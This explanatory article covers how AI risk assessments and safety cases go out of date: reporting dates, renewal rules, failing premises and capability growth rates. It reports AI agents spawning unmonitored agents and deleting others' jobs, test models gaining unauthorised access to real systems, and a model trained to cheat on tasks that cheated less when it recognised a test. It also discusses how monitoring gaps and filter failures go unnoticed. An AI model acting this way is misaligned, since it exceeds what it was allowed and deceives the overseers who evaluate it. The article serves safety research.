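# Keeping AI risk assessments current as capabilities change

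## What AI risk assessments claim, and for how long

An AI risk assessment is a written judgement about the harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the protections around the system are strong enough. Most come from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Managers use them to decide whether to train or release a model. Governments, customers and outside researchers read them to judge how far to trust the model. The assessments cover large harms, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or sabotage by an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who run it.

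An AI risk assessment describes conditions on a particular date, but people rely on it for months afterwards. In many fields this does little harm, because what was assessed changes slowly. A bridge, for example, is much the same six months after it passes inspection. But in six months an AI model may gain new tools and different users, attackers may learn to get around its safeguards, and a stronger successor may be released. How long an assessment stays valid depends first on what it claims.

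### What each document covers

The narrowest document is the system card, which a company publishes when it releases a model. It describes how that one model performed and behaved in tests and which safeguards were in place at release.

A risk report has a wider scope, because the company assesses all its covered models together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, risk reports come out every few months rather than with each release. They cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that the company judges significantly riskier in certain respects than those in earlier reports. For each threat, the company uses test results to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. It then gives an overall level, usually in words, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. In August 2026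 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A company safety framework is an organisation-wide policy that commits the company to certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The independent evaluator METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it must have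 safeguards for a model that reaches "Critical" while the model is still under development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI first designated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold for cybersecurity.

Frameworks also go out of date. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. METR's survey covers version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced about two months after the survey's date. The survey also covers version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

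A capability forecast is a claim about what models will be able to do at a future date. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The doubling time is how long such a measure takes to double. With a doubling time *d*, a horizon of *H* hours grows to *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after a time *t*. For example, a hypothetical horizon of 5 hours that doubles every four months reaches 40 hours in a year.

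### A safety case in miniature

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, from evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for a frontier model. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a developer that shows it ran the best available tests or followed its own framework must also explain why that means the risk is acceptable.

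Suppose a company wants to offer a model called Heron as a coding assistant. A very short safety case for one threat, with every detail invented, might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Heron on the company's website, with web search and a code editor; customers cannot retrain it |
| Claim | Heron does not materially raise the risk of a successful attack on an electricity grid |
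| Argument | Such an attack takes a skilled person about 40 hours of connected work. Heron rarely completes intrusion tasks longer than 5 hours. It therefore cannot carry out the attack, and the distance between 5 and 40 leaves room for ability that the testers missed |
| Evidence | Results of 80 practice intrusions in March; estimates by six security specialists of the time an attack takes; a two-week attempt by outside testers to get more out of Heron with better prompts and tools |

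This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. A developer whose model can do it needs a safeguard argument, which is that the protections around the model work. The factor of eight between 5 and 40 hours is the safety margin. The outside testers' work is elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Only the evidence in the table has a date. The claim is written in the present tense with no date, so a manager who opens the file in December will read it the same way a manager did in April.

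The 5-to-40-hour forecast above is not enough to conclude that this case will last a year, because a trend of that kind usually runs from one new model to the next. Heron itself gains ability only if somebody finds better ways to prompt it, gives it better tools or trains it further. Buhl and colleagues allow for such gains in their own sketch of a safety case. Their hypothetical model is open to anyone with a free online account, and it must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The case includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and another for additional training beyond a tenth of the original computing effort. Once the model's improvement exceeds the buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. The evidence they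 list includes a forecast, based on past trends, of how much the model's abilities will improve after release. An error in that forecast would carry over to the safety case.

Safety cases spread in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics think they create a false sense of assurance. The method is newer in AI, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. Readers still have to extract much of the published reasoning from system cards and risk reports, where the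 argument is often implicit. That makes it harder to see which conclusion no longer holds when a fact changes.

### Four dates

People tend to give a document one date, the day it came out. Four matter here:

- the date of the evidence, when somebody ran the tests or made the observations;
- the coverage date, up to which the authors claim to describe the facts;
- the publication date;
- the last day on which anyone relies on the document.

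In Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment risk, the first three dates differ. Anthropic (2025) focused on the state of risk "as of early summer 2025" and drew largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it finished the main draft and sent it to reviewers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the result on 28 October, ten weeks later. The gap was not careless, since review takes time, and readers can work it out because Anthropic disclosed the dates. The order of the dates can also vary. Here the evidence extended past the period the report was meant to describe, while in other cases a company may base a current claim on tests it ran long before.

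Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish its regular risk reports within 30 days of the date their coverage ends. Reports may include later information, but the policy doesn't guarantee that this information is complete. The policy's introduction is looser, describing the reports as giving the models' safety profile "at the time of publication". Anthropic took the full 30 days for the report it published on 14 August 2026, which covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that coverage ended before the release of a new model, Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

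Authors control the first three dates and seldom state the fourth. In practice the fourth depends on readers, who tend to use the latest document until another replaces it. If reports appear six months apart, the longest interval Anthropic's policy allows, and each describes the world as it was 30 days before publication, then just before the next report a reader is relying on a description about seven months old. Anthropic does promise separate analyses between reports when it deploys a significantly more capable model, so some of the reader's information may be more recent.

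### Stale documents and documents that were never right

A document or forecast is stale when people still rely on it after facts it depends on have changed. An assessment written last week is stale if the company connected the model to a customer's payment system yesterday and staff still cite the assessment without accounting for the change. An assessment from 2023 is not stale if nobody consults it.

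An assessment can also be wrong, or unsupported, on the day it is finished. The August 2026 report contains an example. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from then until April 2026. Anybody who wrote during those eleven months that the filters covered all of Anthropic's traffic was wrong at the time of writing, though the error came to light only later.

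A risk assessment's reasoning can be at fault as well as its facts. Anthropic's previous risk report concluded that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still have been true, but METR's finding means that the argument for it was inadequate from the start, and more frequent reports would not by themselves have fixed it.

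It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an assessment has gone out of date or was wrong from the start. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" may mean that its models had become more dangerous since February, that incidents had revealed a danger already present in February, or both. Similarly, OpenAI first wrote that Astra might reach the Critical level, then became more definite after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, but the model itself may not have changed. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the older document. It matters a good deal to someone designing a remedy, because a rule about renewal deals mainly with change, while errors present from the start call for better review before publication.

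### Three rules for renewal

A calendar rule, such as Anthropic's cycle of risk reports, requires a review after a fixed time, regardless of what has happened. Outsiders can easily check whether the rule was followed, but it does not trigger an earlier review when something changes suddenly.

Under a trigger rule, a named event or measurement sets off the review. Buhl and colleagues give as examples a new jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a significant enhancement after deployment. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 are stricter, requiring the company to start its plan for pausing all affected training runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw (Bu Shuqing, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 2026). Because a trigger rule works only if someone is watching for the trigger, Buhl and colleagues advise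 developers to track the figures their case rests on. For example, a developer whose case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests should measure the share it actually refuses in use.

Under an expiry rule, a document, or a single claim in it, stops being valid after a set date or event unless its authors renew it, and the lapse has a stated consequence, such as restricting the model's use or stopping a training run. Under a calendar rule, by contrast, the old assessment stays in force even if the company misses a scheduled review, so managers can go on citing it. Safety cases presume that a system is unsafe until its developer has shown otherwise, so a system whose safety case has lapsed ought to count as unsafe again.

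Buhl and colleagues come close to proposing such a rule. They write that a developer should state how long a safety case holds and which changes to the system would require an update, and they call the safety case a living document that the developer should maintain throughout the system's life. They mention a validity period of two years in one place and a buffer of one year in another, but these are illustrations, and neither is derived from a rate of progress. At the invented doubling time of four months, capability would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. Buhl and colleagues suggest updates at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both, but do not say how long the intervals should be or what should happen to a deployed model when an update is late. In their conclusion, they list when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment among the questions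 that still need research, and suggest that software and autonomous vehicles may offer lessons.

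## How a safety argument loses its support

To know when a safety case needs renewing, a developer first has to work out which of its premises might fail, and how. The invented case for Heron had several unwritten premises: that customers use the same model the testers examined, that two weeks of outside effort brought out most of its ability, and that 80 practice intrusions are hard enough to show what it can do. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer list such assumptions in the part of the case that defines its scope. Six kinds of change can undermine these assumptions. A developer who watches for only one kind will often miss the others, because they show up in different places and some can be found only by looking for them.

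### A stronger model replaces the one tested

Suppose that in July the company releases Heron 2, which can complete 12-hour intrusion tasks, and customers who open the website now get this model. Everything in the April safety case is still true of Heron, but the company has no safety case for Heron 2. The margin is also smaller, because the 40-hour attack is only 3.3 times as long as the tasks Heron 2 can complete, compared with 8 times for Heron. Anyone who takes "Heron" to mean whatever the company currently offers will wrongly think the April safety case covers Heron 2.

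Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. About six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz describes the jump between the two models as several release cycles' worth. On 8 May, METR published its outside review of the February report's section on automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which notes that the February report does not apply to Mythos Preview. Neither organization made a mistake, since Anthropic had assessed the new model separately and METR reviewed the report it had received. But when the independent review of the February argument became public, that argument no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model.

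Developers also carry arguments over from old models to new ones. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier Claude models as one reason to think hidden, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. That is reasonable evidence as long as new models resemble old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and Mowshowitz expects them to. A model that understands how much it would lose by being caught might hold back until it had a good chance of succeeding, well after it became able to act. If he is right, a clean record over several models is weak evidence about the next one.

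A test result can be out of date even before anyone uses the new model. Anthropic briefly reviews a model before deploying it internally, and according to Mowshowitz the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints (versions saved earlier in training). The company first deployed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for limited use in places with better controls. The Next Web reports that in August Model 2 had still not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests.

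### The same model does more

People can learn to get more out of a model without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the techniques then in use and converted their benefits into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, the gain from a technique is *C*′/*C*, where *C*′ is the estimated amount of training computing the model would have needed to match its score with the technique without using it.

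Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, for fine-tuning that cost about a thousandth of the original training. Other results in the survey show how varied the sources of improvement are:

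| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent software that hands sub-tasks to copies of the model | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one a second model rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
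| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates entirely on other researchers' published results, which often yielded only a lower bound, and they place little confidence in any single figure. The gains also varied by task. Fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions improved its ability to follow instructions by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but it gave no improvement on many other language tests. The combined effect of the techniques was unknown.

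These figures do not transfer directly to Heron's safety margin. A fivefold gain in training compute does not mean a model can complete tasks five times as long, and competent testers in 2026 would already use most of the techniques in the table. Improvements beyond the methods the testers used could undermine a written safety case. The survey gives reason to expect some, because developers kept improving on earlier techniques, and several techniques began to work only when models became large enough.

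A developer who waited to reassess until further training had used a tenth of the original computing, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sample case, would miss nearly all the fine-tuning in the survey. The amount of computing used is therefore a poor warning sign, and the developer would do better to rerun the tests with the best current methods. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer defined by ability, with protective measures starting below the level considered dangerous.

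Another company's release can also make an existing model more capable. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts an unauthorised attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology. To measure its defences, the company fine-tuned base models on its own production transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cyberattack, but results in biology were mixed. So an inability argument for a model that outsiders can retrain depends partly on which stronger models' outputs they can train it on, which the argument's author can't control.

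### A safeguard stops working and nobody notices

If a safeguard argument rests on a filter that screens a share *c* of harmful requests and stops a share *r* of those it screens, the filter stops *c* × *r* of all harmful requests. Tests on dangerous prompts measure *r*, which can stay at 99% even when a wrong setting reduces *c* to zero for a whole group of users.

This happened with Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, which did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers for training. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic later judged many vendors' screening too weak. A flag for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have detected, so no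 reviewer saw a warning.

After the discovery, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

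Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz doubts this as a general point, arguing that someone held up by a single missing step might get past it in one conversation. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful content, since staff read only 92 transcripts. The search is fairly good evidence that no large or obvious misuse took place, but weaker evidence that there was no subtle misuse in a few conversations. Anthropic also concluded more broadly that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It went back to its February report, which "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised the risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological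 weapons at that date from "very low" to "low".

No review of the model's capabilities would have caught the gap. If Anthropic had repeated every biology test monthly for those eleven months, it would have measured how much help the model could give without protection, which was the same whether or not the contractors' traffic was filtered. Testing the classifiers on dangerous prompts would have confirmed only that they worked when they ran. A reviewer who counted alarms would have seen none from these platforms, but the same would be true if the filter was running and the contractors were behaving well. Anthropic could have found the gap with either of two simple checks, comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number screened or sending a harmless test message that should set off the filter. But someone would first have had to recognize that the platforms could be a source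 of risk.

The contractors' traffic went unscreened from the first day, but old settings can also leave activity unmonitored later. In another incident in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Leftover instructions caused it to start more agents without permission checks, and none of them were monitored. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted many of other people's jobs. Mowshowitz reports that filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of training data had also failed for several model generations before anyone noticed.

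Containment can also fail without anyone noticing. When a company tests the hacking ability of a model whose safeguards are deliberately turned off, safety depends on the model being unable to reach real targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models reached the internet through a misconfigured outside test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Mowshowitz reports that 141,006 runs had unintended internet access, and that Anthropic found them only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. According to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations that had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner. US congressman Greg Casar has since asked Anthropic whether anyone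 saw unexpected outbound network traffic before 23 July. Noticing such traffic could have exposed the fault while the tests were still running.

### The test stops informing

A test can lose its value even if the model, its safeguards and its users all stay the same. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, points out that organisations keep producing scores and grades that no longer reflect real risk. It cites BenchRisk, an independent framework for judging benchmarks, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. MLCommons' own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. The consortium has an interest in that comparison, though it expects AILuminate to degrade too. The warning signs it looks for include scores bunched near the maximum and questions that no longer distinguish between models.

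A high score affects a safety argument differently depending on what the test measures. If Heron's successor solves all 80 practice intrusions, the inability argument no longer holds, and the same test cannot measure how much more capable the next model is. High scores on a test of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, are meant to reassure. Models may keep getting those scores because they learned the published questions in training, and the results would give nobody a reason to be alarmed.

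Anthropic met the first of these problems when judging whether AI could automate its research. The Next Web reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains, and Anthropic kept its rating at "low" with less confidence. It also introduced a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The test can therefore still register gains, although Mythos 5's lower score than Mythos Preview, its predecessor, suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

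Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which can change the result. In an Anthropic experiment that Mowshowitz describes, researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek reward by whatever means worked, then gave it coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated often. When they presented the task as a test of cheating, it cheated significantly less and frequently reasoned that the test called for restraint. The same label made no significant difference to the model before this training. The experiment shows that a low rate of cheating can reflect what the model believes about the test. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary models behave this way, because the researchers deliberately produced a model that cheats and told it about the test.

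Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment assessments, though it allows that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz replies that the assessments are undermined most when the model is dangerous, which is the case that matters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safe model always passes a test, and a misaligned one that does not recognise the test passes 40% of the time. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion of misalignment should lower it to about 4% after a pass. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test nine times in ten and always passes when it does. Its overall pass rate rises to 94%, and a pass lowers the suspicion only to about 9.5%. If a developer gave the same test to successive models, each better at recognising it, the models would keep passing, but each pass would be weaker evidence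 of safety than the last.

### The users, the access or the scale change

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a single capability test can serve both. They need separate safety cases because Anthropic released them differently. Fable 5 was released generally with broader blocking classifiers, and its safety depends largely on how well those classifiers work against anyone who signs up. Mythos 5 stayed available by invitation only, and its safety depends largely on who is invited. If Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to the public without changing its safeguards, measurements of the model would stay the same, but the argument for its safety would lose its main support.

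What a model can access also matters. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, a model acted on its own against real targets. An assessment that assumed a closed test network would not have covered those actions.

A safety argument can lose its support just because more people use the system. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and people make 100 such requests a month, one gets through. If the service grows until they make 10,000 a month, a hundred get through, even though the filter works as well as before. A developer that must keep the risk from the whole deployment under a yearly limit, as in Buhl and colleagues' sample case, would need to revise the safety case as the number of users rose, even if each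 user posed the same risk.

The people misusing a model may change too. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, note that in late 2025 suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. By September 2026 the company was reporting similar campaigns by criminal groups and hacktivists. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, AI developing new exploits is a smaller danger than attackers working faster, more widely and with fewer resources. A premise such as "only well-funded groups could carry this out" can therefore become false even if the most skilled attackers are no more capable than before.

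How soon a developer learns of such changes depends on its monitoring. Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is evidence that the safeguard works, but it weakens any earlier document that relied on how little misuse the company had seen. Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, none of which looks harmful alone. Anthropic has caught several that way, which is one reason it is moving towards keeping 30 days of data for its most capable models.

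### The comparison changes

Developers sometimes judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to a danger that already exists. If a rival's model, or one that anyone can download, already gives the same help, another release may change little. Mowshowitz notes approvingly that Anthropic's August report considers both marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so its obligations depend partly on what other companies do.

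The marginal comparison makes sense for deciding whether to release one model, but its conclusion can become outdated even if that model doesn't change. Suppose the company behind Heron argues that its next model adds little risk because a rival already offers an equally dangerous one to everybody. Two months later, the rival puts its model behind strict controls. The argument no longer holds, but the company's staff may not have noticed because they have been watching their own product. The claim that two models are equally dangerous is also often poorly supported from the start. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are as capable as the restricted Mythos 5, but presents this as a personal opinion. Testing both models with the same tools and the same effort would provide much better evidence.

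A developer's own releases also affect what its rivals offer. Anthropic acknowledges that others train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own AI development and pick up its research. A rival may therefore have a comparable model partly because of the company's previous release, so citing that model to justify the next release would be somewhat circular. Small increases in risk also add up. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, fifteen releases double it, though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A statement of absolute risk guards against this buildup, which is a good reason to require one alongside the comparison with rivals.

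Companies can also change the standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company stated that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who sees "below the threshold" in two reports can therefore no longer infer that the risk stayed the same between them. The revision may still be an improvement. Mowshowitz worries that it is too narrow but accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario.

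The table gives, for each type of premise, the changes that undermine it and an observation that would reveal them.

| Premise | What undermines it | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the testers examined | A successor, or a later version from the same training run | The version named in the safety case differs from the one now serving users |
| The testers brought out nearly all the model's ability | New tools or agent software, fine-tuning, more computing time, outputs of a stronger model to train on | The same weights score higher when testers use the best current methods |
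| The safeguard covers all the traffic and works | Wrong or forgotten settings, deliberate loosening, new jailbreaks | More exchanges took place than the filter screened, a harmless test message sets off no alarm, or red-teamers get through more often |
| A good test score means low risk | Saturation, test questions in the training data, models that recognise the test | Scores bunch near the maximum, or behaviour shifts when testers add or remove signs of a test |
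| Users, access and volume are as the case describes | Wider release, new tools or internet access, growth, new kinds of attacker | Access lists and usage counts differ from those in the case, or a new detection method finds misuse that older ones missed |
| The release adds little to existing danger | A rival restricts its model, a release speeds up rivals, the company rewrites its threshold | Fresh tests of the alternatives now available give a different gap, or the model fails under the old wording of the threshold |

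## How fast AI capabilities outgrow a written assessment

Evaluators measure how quickly models gain ability, so a reader can estimate how far models have advanced since a developer wrote an inability argument. Nobody publishes figures on how often companies misconfigure their filters or rivals change their access rules.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known figures are METR's time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, and for the rest it relies mainly on expert estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that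 takes a person *h* hours, the curve has roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't imply even odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

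In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR reported that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to METR's end-of-year update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The older tasks had become too easy, and METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours on them were unreliable.

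### What the doubling time means for a document

With a doubling time of *T* months, a document *t* months old is behind by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). The table shows this factor for the doubling time METR currently reports and for the one it reported in March 2025.

| Age of the document | Growth if *T* = 3.6 months | Growth if *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
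| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Under Anthropic's longest reporting interval, a reader may be relying on a description about seven months old. In that time, the best models' time horizon would have doubled at the old rate and nearly quadrupled at the current rate. A developer who reviews a document yearly and still plans on the old rate allows for slightly more than threefold growth between reviews, while the current rate implies tenfold growth.

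The formula assumes that the doubling time, *T*, stays constant, but it has changed. A safety case that relies on an estimate of *T* therefore has another premise that can go out of date.

### How firm the 3.6 months is

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have few successful human attempts and others have none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If a doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10% in either direction, the time horizon would grow by about 8 to 13 times in a year. That range is wide, but it would not change the decision to review a year-old document.

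The horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. This error wouldn't change the trend, because it would raise or lower all the models' horizons together, but it would change the safety margin. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress, so a developer who underestimates the horizon by that much starts with an assessment that is in effect about four months old.

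Uncertainty about a single model can be larger still. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress at the current rate. She says the range is this wide because METR had few very long tasks and had more often guessed than measured how long they take people, and because models could already complete nearly all of the test.

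The new tasks relieve some of this pressure, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on tasks that last several days takes a lot of skilled labour, and some of the most important work has no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 3.6-month figure mostly describes work whose answers a program can check.

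Equal multiples of time horizon may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose close to steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is not reassuring for safety, because the recent doublings, at longer task lengths, required larger gains in ability than some of the earlier ones.

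### Rates in hacking and in learning from experience

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity at a stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded even that trend. Over six months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the November rate and 2.4 at the February rate. An assessment that relied on the November estimate would have needed correcting within three months.

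To check whether its February figure depended on any one model, AISI left out each model in turn, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The main weakness is that only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The figures therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could get from the same model.

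Test scores show the same movement. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and later completed 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A doubling time describes such scores poorly because they can't exceed 100%, so a score of 50% can double only once more. But if a written assessment relied on models failing nearly 90% of these tasks, that premise was no longer true once they completed half.

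Agents are also learning faster from their environment. Across 134 real-world tasks, in fields that include scientific discovery and software engineering, their learning speed has roughly doubled every three months from one generation of models to the next. If that continued, it would grow 16-fold in a year. An inability argument based on short tests could become outdated as this speed rises, because a model that learns faster gains more from extra hours on the same task.

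### Faster progress inside one company

METR's time horizons cover only public models, but developers also have stronger models that they have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, the pace may keep rising as the models that help with the research improve.

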